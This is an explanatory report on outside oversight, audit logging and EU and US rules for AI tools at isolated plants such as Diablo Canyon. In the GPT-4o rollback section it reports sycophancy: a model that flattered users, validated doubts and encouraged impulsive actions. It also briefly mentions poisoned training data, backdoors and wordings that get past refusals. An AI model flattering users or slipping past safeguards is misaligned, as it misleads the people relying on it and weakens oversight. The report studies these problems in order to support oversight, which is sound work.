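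### When a patch stops the plant

Operators have a good reason to patch slowly. A faulty update can stop equipment from communicating or take it offline, and a plant may have no spare controller for testing the update. In IT Brew's *What should IT take away from cyberattacks on water infrastructure?*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam says OT staff worry about damaging old equipment. Rafe Pilling of Sophos, quoted in the same article, recommends first asking the manufacturer about an upgrade, then using measures such as isolation if there isn't one. According to POWER, many patches also require a planned outage and the supplier's cooperation.

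Patrick Miller argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* that when a control system can't be patched within three days, the only timeline its owner controls is how long the system stays exposed to the internet. An air-gapped site has already ended that exposure, so its remaining risk comes from people and files inside.

The operators' argument is also much stronger for a turbine controller than for an AI server that only answers questions. If an update breaks the maintenance assistant, technicians can use the manuals while staff reinstall the old version. A plant that patches the assistant on the same schedule as its controllers leaves it exposed for months to avoid a disruption that may last only an afternoon.

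A server that helps run a microgrid needs more care, but staff can update it without waiting for a full shutdown. They can hand control to the conventional controller, install the update during the day while the battery is full, and leave the conventional controller in charge until the new version passes its tests.

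## Outside oversight at Diablo Canyon and in the GPT-4o rollback

Staff can carry a patch into an isolated plant only after someone, usually outside the plant, has found the flaw. Likewise, when an AI tool's users don't notice its bad answers, someone else has to find the fault. Outsiders can look for such faults by visiting, as inspectors do at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California that runs an AI tool on its own servers. If a service is connected, they can also monitor it remotely, as OpenAI did in April 2025 before it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

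### The document tool at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses Neutron Enterprise, search software from the start-up Atomic Canyon. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and PG&E estimates that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year (the work of seven or eight full-time employees) searching them.

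Like the pumping station's assistant, the tool searches by meaning, and it also writes short summaries of what it finds. Commercial models struggled with nuclear jargon, so Atomic Canyon trained its own search models on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, using about 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the first users could search only public regulatory documents, and that PG&E planned to add the plant's internal documents later that year. Staff have used the tool regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

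The tool is not allowed to make decisions. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at PG&E, told The Markup that it was a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Staff are supposed to check that its results are correct. These limits appear to be PG&E's own policy, which it could change. One of the plant's directors told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that he wanted to use the tool to develop procedures, training and assessments. That would be a considerable step, because operators follow procedures, while engineers use search results only to find what to read.

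PG&E installed eight H100 graphics processors at the plant to run Neutron Enterprise. Zawalick and Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, both said in 2025 that they were installing the software without cloud access so that sensitive documents would stay on site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes it as running behind a company's firewall. These accounts are good evidence that the system was local, but not that it was air-gapped. It is less certain where the software runs today, because a 2026 KCBX report cites only a 2024 press release that called the deployment "on-site".

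### What anyone has published about its accuracy

In September 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that its search model placed the correct result in the top ten about 98 percent of the time and in the top five about 93 percent of the time. These figures measure the search model on a new benchmark, not the summaries that staff read at Diablo Canyon. The Raspberry Pi experiment showed that a good search doesn't guarantee a good answer.

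There appears to be no public evaluation of the tool's answers at the plant. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the industry lacked standard benchmarks for such products, and that Atomic Canyon would develop a set with Idaho National Laboratory. Latitude Media's *Atomic Canyon, Idaho National Labs to set AI standards for nuclear* reported that the two planned to release their standards publicly. A supplier that helps write the test for its own product has an obvious interest in the result, but others could at least repeat a public test.

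In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched a second assistant, NIVA, for American nuclear plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry organisations helped develop and validate it. Validating a tool for many plants is a promising form of outside oversight, because no single plant has to pay for all of it. But a good result for NIVA wouldn't show how well Neutron Enterprise works with Diablo Canyon's own records.

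### A nuclear language model trained on one graphics processor

A nuclear operator can also train its own model without a supplier. In *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025) trained one on a single graphics processor, using one open-access textbook about Canada's CANDU reactors. Several of the researchers work for Ontario Power Generation, which runs such reactors. The model has the same number of layers and the same vocabulary as the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It can process only 256 tokens at a time, and many plant procedures are far longer.

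The researchers trained the model on 20 passes through the textbook, then gave it the beginnings of sentences to continue. It used nuclear terms, sometimes in relevant places, but usually became incoherent after a few tokens. They report no score for factual accuracy and did no safety test, so the study gives no reason to trust the model's answers. It does show that an operator can carry out the whole process on its own equipment, and the researchers say others could repeat it behind an air gap.

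The approach has one advantage for an audit, which is that an examiner could read the entire training text. That is impossible with a model trained on much of the public web, where a few hundred poisoned documents can go unnoticed. But one textbook was far too little to produce a useful model. Anwar and colleagues suggest starting from a small general model next time, but an examiner would then have to ask again what that model was trained on.

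### Separation, plant changes and resident inspectors

The NRC's strictest computer rules cover equipment that keeps a reactor safe. Section 73.54 of its regulations requires plants to protect digital systems that perform safety, security or emergency functions, as well as supporting systems whose compromise would affect those functions. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable design with numbered security levels. Level 4 is the most protected, the reverse of the Purdue model's numbering. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back, and a diode can enforce this.

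Section 50.59 lets a company change equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC first, provided that the change does not alter the operating limits in the licence and passes eight tests. For example, the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally, or make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover. If the change fails any of the tests, the company needs a licence amendment. The company applies the tests itself, keeps its written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

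Resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant, can then check such judgements. Section 50.70 gives them the same access as regular plant employees, subject to identity, security and radiation checks, and lets the NRC inspect records and premises. They can watch a test, read a pump's maintenance history or ask why the company decided that a change needed no approval. Specialists visit to inspect areas such as cyber security.

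According to NRC (2026), Diablo Canyon receives thousands of hours of inspection a year. Slides published by San Luis Obispo County list six findings from 2025, all of very low safety significance. These results cover the whole plant, so they are not evidence about its AI tool. The NRC is making reforms meant to streamline its work, so both the rules and the amount of inspection may change.

### Which powers reach a search tool

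| Rule or power | Reactor protection system | Document tool with no safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from outside networks | Applies in full | Probably applies only if the tool connects to a protected system or supports an emergency function |
| Review of plant changes | Applies to the equipment | Probably doesn't apply to the tool, but can apply to a procedure that staff change with its help |
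| Accuracy of information sent to the NRC | Applies | Applies to anything staff copy from the tool into a submission |
| Inspectors' access | Equipment, tests and records | Inspectors can watch staff use the tool and read whatever records the plant keeps |

The third row comes from section 50.9, which requires any information a company gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. This matters at Diablo Canyon because PG&E wants help with licence amendments, which can involve days or weeks of searching before anyone starts to write. PG&E remains responsible for a false statement whether an engineer or a language model wrote the first draft.

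Most of these powers therefore apply to the tool indirectly, through the work it influences. Suppose an engineer asks for the wear limit of a pump and the tool summarises an outdated document. No rule required the NRC to test the tool beforehand. If the engineer uses the figure in a safety-related design calculation, the NRC's quality rules require someone else to verify the design, and an inspector may later choose that calculation to examine. The mistake will be found only if the verifier or the inspector checks the figure against the current document.

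Lauderdale told The Markup that AI search isn't risky because workers can return to their old methods when it fails to find something. That fallback works when the tool returns nothing, but less well when it returns nine relevant reports and misses the tenth, because the engineer has no reason to keep looking.

The NRC also had little AI-specific guidance to apply. A report it sponsored in October 2024 found fewer than 100 regulatory gaps concerning AI, but no practical outside standards that could help fill them. Lauderdale said Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC voluntarily and that he "wouldn't claim" an official relationship.

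### A safety committee that learned of the tool from the news

A state-appointed Independent Safety Committee with three members also examines Diablo Canyon from outside. CPUC, California's utility regulator, says the committee visits the site, holds public meetings and writes an annual report with recommendations. The committee can also send people to the plant for detailed discussions. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) records three days of meetings on subjects ranging from an emergency exercise to long-term equipment plans.

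The committee first heard about PG&E's deal with Atomic Canyon from media reports, its lawyer told The Markup. A representative then made two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, after which the committee called the plant's use of AI "positive" and reported no safety concerns. But its assessment came months before regular use began and covered a narrower tool than the one PG&E planned, since the first users could search only public documents.

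The committee has since returned to the subject. Mothers for Peace, a local group, lists current and future uses of AI at the plant among the topics for the committee's October 2025 meeting. In December, PG&E demonstrated the tool to Richard McWhorter, one of the committee's consultants. He saw no significant safety concern in PG&E's plans but advised the committee to review them frequently, according to KCBX. That advice is sensible because the tool's uses are expanding. A demonstration is a weaker check than a test in which the visitor chooses the questions, since the operator naturally shows what works.

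### Five days in April 2025

Inspectors would have had little chance of catching the GPT-4o fault, because it appeared and disappeared within days. OpenAI gave the fullest account of the model's sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

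| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT users |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving; late that night, changed the standing instructions that it receives before every conversation |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Announced the rollback |

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Users then posted examples of the flattery online, and OpenAI reviewed their feedback along with its own internal signals.

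Staff at a single site might not have noticed this fault. A technician who suggests that a valve should open at 16 bar has no reason to complain when the model agrees. Many users would have to compare answers to see that the model agrees with everyone.

OpenAI could repair the model without any action from users because it ran on OpenAI's computers. The company first reduced the flattery with the new instructions, then replaced the faulty model with the older one. But the same central control had allowed the fault to reach every user. User feedback had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

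### An offline copy of the same fault

An ordinary waterworks could not have run GPT-4o behind an air gap, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's parameter files. But if the waterworks had installed an open-weight model with the same fault on 26 April, its air-gapped server could not have received the complaints posted on the internet. The server would have kept its old instructions and faulty parameters until a person changed them.

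With quarterly transfers and two weeks of testing, a replacement model might take 104 days to go into service. If the waterworks had kept its previous model file, a colleague with an internet connection could telephone the site about the fault, and staff could reload the old model the same day. Staff therefore need news of the fault more urgently than they need the new file, and the news is much easier to deliver.

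When an open-weight model turns out to be faulty, its publisher often can't write to its users as a car manufacturer would, because it doesn't have their addresses. People can download the file from public sites and pass it on. A waterworks that runs such a model therefore has to assign an employee to follow the publisher's notices, just as it needs someone to watch for security advisories.

Slow updates also help a site avoid faults, but only those that outsiders find quickly. A site that collected the latest model on one random day each quarter would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of choosing one of the four days between the release and the start of the rollback. A connected service that updates automatically delivers every faulty version to its users. A backdoor that stays hidden for years would pass through a quarterly transfer unnoticed.

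### What a provider sees and what it costs

| What a provider can notice | How it shows up in a connected service | What an isolated site needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Unusual requests, or the same pattern from several accounts | Someone other than the users to review requests |
| A fault shared by many customers | Similar complaints from unrelated customers | Notices carried in or telephoned from outside |
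| A failed safeguard | A wording that gets past the model's refusals, which the provider can then block for everyone | Regular tests with newly discovered wordings |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had noticed attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to break into other organisations. It closed their accounts and notified affected organisations. No provider could have seen the attackers if they had used an open-weight model on their own computers. Likewise, at an isolated plant, only the operator can notice that a contractor keeps asking the AI how to disable a turbine's protective trip.

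In return, the provider gets access to sensitive information. A question about a failed pump can reveal which equipment the plant uses and what is wrong with it. The provider may promise not to train on this material and to delete it soon, but the operator can't check this directly. Several of the benefits in the table also shrink if the provider sees less, because it can't find a pattern of misuse in conversations it never examines. PG&E avoided sending such material by keeping the tool on site, and the owners of the two gas plants also barred usage statistics from leaving.

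The provider can also change the model without the operator's consent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. A plant that had just finished testing its maintenance questions on GPT-4o would have had to start again. Some providers let business customers stay on a fixed version, which gives them more control until the provider retires it, but a customer who stays on a faulty version misses the automatic repair.

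Remote monitoring and on-site oversight can't replace each other. OpenAI could see that GPT-4o agreed too readily, but a remote provider can't see the metal plate on a relief valve. Someone in the plant can compare the tool's answer with the plate and find out whether technicians check its sources or simply believe it.

### Arranging inspection at an isolated site

An air gap prevents the provider from monitoring the system, but inspectors can still visit in person. Diablo Canyon gets this kind of scrutiny because the law requires it and there is funding for it. According to CPUC, most of the state committee's 2024–2025 budget came from PG&E's revenues, and so from its customers. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A small waterworks has no resident inspector and would have to arrange visits itself.

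On a useful visit, the inspector would test the assistant on the working server rather than watch a demonstration like the one PG&E gave McWhorter. The inspector should bring questions with known answers, including some that the assistant ought to refuse. Neither the supplier nor the site should provide the questions, and some should change each time so that nobody can prepare the system for them. The inspector should also suggest wrong values, such as 16 bar for a valve that opens at 6 bar, to see whether the model agrees. Comparing the installed model and software with the latest fault notices may also reveal a problem that became public months earlier, so the inspector should do that too.

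Utilities could share the cost. If 50 sites each had two visits a year and each visit took two days, inspections would take 200 days a year, roughly one full-time job. An inspector who worked for all 50 could also notice the same fault at several of them, which would restore some of a provider's view across sites, and could warn the other sites without taking data from any plant.

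## Audit records and legal duties at an offline site

An inspector who visits an isolated site can test how the AI system works that day, but needs records to find out why a technician set a relief valve to 16 bar four months earlier. A local system can produce fuller records than a cloud customer usually gets, but those records are controlled by the operator, who may be to blame for an accident.

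### Reconstructing one recommendation

| Item | Question it answers | Who can record it better |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | Which model answered? | Local site; a cloud customer usually sees only a model name |
| Software version | Which inference server ran the model? | Local site |
| Settings, including the random seed | Could another run have given a different answer? | Local site; cloud services reveal only some settings |
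| Full input | What did the model read, including its standing instructions? | Local site, if the cloud provider adds instructions of its own |
| Retrieved documents | Which passages, from which edition of the manual? | Equal, if the cloud customer runs the search itself |
| Output | What did the technician read? | Equal |
| Operator's action | What did the technician do next? | Neither; it happens outside the AI system |
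| Trusted time | In what order did all this happen? | Cloud customer |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that an offline assistant can also log the search scores for each question, the result of the checks on the document pack, and whether the gate blocked an answer. They say this evidence is hard to get from cloud services. They did not compare their logs with a cloud provider's, but the first three rows of the table support their claim.

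The operator's action is the easiest item to lose. The data historian stores changes made by a controller, but if the technician turns a valve by hand, the only trace may be a work order. The work order should therefore give the number of the log entry the technician relied on. Without that link, an auditor can show that the assistant gave a wrong pressure but not that anyone used it.

CISA and its partners advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, if an AI agent changed a setting through a technician's account, the change would be recorded under the technician's name.

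An isolated server can't check its clock over the internet, and no cloud provider keeps a second set of timestamps. If the server's clock is four minutes slow, an answer logged at 14:02 really appeared at 14:06. A technician who turned a valve at 14:04 would seem to have followed advice that she had not yet seen. Staff can limit this problem by comparing the server's clock with an outside one at every data transfer and logging the difference.

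### A tamper-evident log

Anyone with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log file. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a hash computed from its own record and the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

H is the hash function. A real log would use one such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100, and the records are 16, 12 and 4 bar, three pressures that the assistant recommended.

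- h_1: 37 × 100 + 16 = 3,716, so the hash is 716.
- h_2: 37 × 716 + 12 = 26,504, so the hash is 504.
- h_3: 37 × 504 + 4 = 18,652, so the hash is 652.

The first valve should have been set to 6 bar. After an accident, someone changes the first record from 16 to 6. Its hash should now be 706, but the log still has 716, so a check will reveal the change. If the forger also replaces 716 with 706, the second record's hash will be wrong, because it should now be 134 and the log has 504.

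But whoever controls the machine can simply recompute every hash:

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Forged record | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bar | 716 | 6 bar | 706 |
| 2 | 12 bar | 504 | 12 bar | 134 |
| 3 | 4 bar | 652 | 4 bar | 962 |

The forged log is internally consistent, so an examiner who has only the machine can't tell that it was changed. But an examiner who wrote down the log's final number, 652, before the accident came to light would see that it is now 962.

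The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a patient forger could find other records that also end in 652. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, which fit on one line. An employee can print the latest hash each week and hand it to someone outside the company. The hash reveals practically nothing about the plant, so the company can do this and still keep its data on site.

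The recipient should be someone with no reason to help the operator, such as a regulator or an insurer. The AI supplier is a poor choice as the only recipient because it may also want to hide a wrong answer.

An outside copy protects only the entries made before it was handed over. With weekly copies, someone could still rewrite up to a week of records. An outward data diode could send a hash every minute and reduce that period to a minute, but the site would no longer be fully air-gapped.

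A hash chain doesn't help if the records were incomplete or, like Stuxnet's readings, false from the start. An operator could leave out embarrassing questions, and every hash would still match. But because of the outside copy, anyone who wants to falsify the log has to do so before the next handover, when they may not yet know there will be an accident to hide.

### Which tools EU law treats as high-risk

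The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main high-risk requirements for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

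It also changes the definition of a safety component. A system now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. A system used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify.

A model that stops a chlorine pump when it predicts an overdose is clearly a safety component. One that schedules pumping for hours when electricity is cheap probably isn't, provided its failure can't endanger anyone. The pumping station's assistant is harder to classify. Its supplier could call it user assistance, and the amendment's preamble lets the provider determine a system's purpose. But if the assistant gave a wrong relief pressure, someone could be injured, so the test based on failure may apply. The supplier could reply that a competent technician would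 check the plate on the valve. A cautious utility should assume that an assistant that answers questions about safety settings is high-risk.

Isolating a system doesn't change its classification, but it can affect who is responsible for it. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can also put a system into service for its own use. A waterworks that builds its own safety tool from an open-weight model is therefore likely to be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

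Such a waterworks may also have trouble complying with the rule on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. The rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it requires a waterworks that downloads an open-weight language model to have an agreement with the model's publisher, even though the publisher doesn't know the waterworks is using it.

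Under the amendment, a system already in use before the high-risk requirements apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A privately owned plant that installs a safety model in November 2027 and never changes it could therefore avoid the requirements indefinitely, which gives the plant a reason to keep an ageing model. The amendment leaves unclear whether a new model file counts as a significant design change.

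### Logging, retention and human oversight

The July amendment did not change the Act's articles on logs and human oversight. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. For a water or electricity system, the article does not list the fields a log must contain, so a log could satisfy it without all eight items in the table above.

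Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. At an isolated site, this duty will usually fall on the deployer, because the provider has no copy. Six months is too short for a site that an inspector visits once a year, since staff could have deleted half of the year's records. It is also too short to find a backdoor or slow drift.

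Storing logs for longer costs little. If staff ask 200 questions a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, a year's log is about 1.5 gigabytes. But a log of questions from named technicians is personal data, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that local storage doesn't automatically satisfy the EU's rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. A site could replace names with staff numbers and store the list that matches numbers to names separately.

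Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A technician with no phone signal can overrule the assistant only if she has something to check it against, such as a paper manual. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

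### Monitoring a system that sends nothing

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor its performance after sale by collecting and analysing relevant data throughout the system's life. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the article does not require a live connection. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk requirements apply.

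The provider of an air-gapped system has to get its information through people. The contract could require the following:

- **Monthly summary:** The site sends one page with the number of questions, refusals and corrections by staff, the results of its fixed test questions, and the model's hash.
- **Urgent reports:** Staff telephone the provider as soon as they suspect that the system has contributed to an accident.
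- **Notices from the provider:** The provider telephones a named employee when it learns of a fault at another site. CISA and its partners also want suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice.
- **Site visits:** The provider's engineers may read the full logs and test the working system, under agreed rules about what they can take away.

A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy probably wouldn't show up on the summary page. The visits are meant to find such faults, but a provider with a thousand isolated customers can't visit each one often. It could visit a random sample each year, which would reveal a fault common to all sites but probably miss one at a single plant.

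The operator should also look for a clause that says the product must not become part of a high-risk system. A utility that uses an ordinary product for a safety purpose can become the provider in law. The original provider must then normally explain the product's known limitations and ways of failing, but under the amended Act such a clause releases it from that duty.

### Deadlines after a serious incident

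A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to certain kinds of harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a probable link to the AI system. It also has a final deadline:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
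| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the provider's time may start before the news leaves the site. If a dosing model makes a water supply permanently unusable on a Friday evening, the report is due by Sunday evening. A phone call to the provider is quick enough, but a log sent with the next quarterly transfer would be far too late. The first report is allowed to be incomplete.

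Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first, then the authorities. A waterworks that built its own tool is also the provider, so it has to file the provider's report itself.

The two-day deadline will rarely apply, because the disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's draft guidance links "serious" to an imminent threat (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A brief interruption like Braham's would almost certainly not qualify, even if an AI system had caused it. Under this article, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules must report only infringements of fundamental rights.

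The amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, but not the article on incident reporting. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on a water utility's AI, which means no effect before 2 December 2027.

After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. At an isolated site, the provider has to get an engineer there quickly or ask staff to collect the evidence. Staff should copy the whole drive before reloading the previous model, because reloading could overwrite the evidence.

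### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

The guidance by CISA and its partners covers much of the same ground as the AI Act, but it is voluntary. It favours local systems in some respects and also asks for things that an air gap makes difficult:

| What the agencies recommend | What it means at an air-gapped site |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the supplier can work on premises or without constant internet access | The site already needs this |
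| Push data out of OT for AI to use, with no lasting access back in | A person has to carry the data out, or the site needs a diode |
| Update and validate models regularly | Updates wait for the next transfer |
| Monitor performance and review it with suppliers | Monitoring works locally; suppliers have to visit or receive summaries |
| Return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails | This works without a connection |

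These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the agencies never recommend an air gap for AI. Like Vaughan, they prefer to keep the AI outside the OT network and send data to it. The supplier can then update the model without having access to the plant's controls. This arrangement works for a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but not for one that runs on a PLC.

The agencies recommend testing in stages. Operators should start on test equipment, which can be a rough imitation at first, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then continue testing in the working plant. Simulated controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter. An air-gapped site needs a spare set of equipment for these tests and should not copy real plant data to a connected test machine.

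For systems in use, the agencies want operators to list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A detector that checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks will raise about nine false alarms a year. If the pump has one real fault a year and the detector finds it, nine out of ten alarms are false. An auditor can work this out only if the log also includes the checks that raised no alarm.

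The agencies also advise operators to add possible AI failures to their existing safety procedures, including instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Incident response plans should cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary malfunctions. The agencies recommend caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

Their firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. The AI Act does not forbid this use but attaches duties to it. An operator that follows both would keep language models out of safety decisions and keep full records of their advice. If the technician at the pumping station sets whatever pressure the assistant gives, the language model is making the decision in practice, even though she formally makes it.

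### Records, explanations and independent examination

Even a complete record may not explain an answer. If the gate blocked a question because it scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.50, the log gives the full reason, since the gate is a fixed rule. If the model was given the right page and still answered 16 bar, the log shows what happened but not why. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis say their records show why the system answered or refused, which is true of the fixed rules but not of refusals by the model itself.

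The agencies suggest asking for AI output that documents how the system reached its decision. A language model's account of its reasoning is weak evidence, because it is also generated text and may be as wrong as the answer. The assistant at the two gas plants found the right signals and then probably misdescribed them. The agencies acknowledge that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.

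A log is also weak evidence until someone independent examines it, and the AI Act does not guarantee such an examination before sale. According to the European Parliament and Council, only biometric systems, among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, currently fall within the scope of outside assessment bodies. The provider of a safety component for a waterworks therefore assesses its own product.

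National authorities supervise AI systems after sale. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but not for those used in critical infrastructure. National authorities can inspect sites, though the Act does not provide for resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The December 2025 guidance recommends regular security audits but accepts proof that the supplier has conducted them, so the audits need not be independent.

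After checking the log against the hash held outside, an examiner can test a random sample of entries instead of reading them all. For each sampled entry, the examiner can confirm the model's hash, repeat the question and compare the answer with work orders. If 2 percent of the entries are faulty, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one faulty entry. The operator must not choose the sample, and for some entries the examiner should go to the valve and read the plate.
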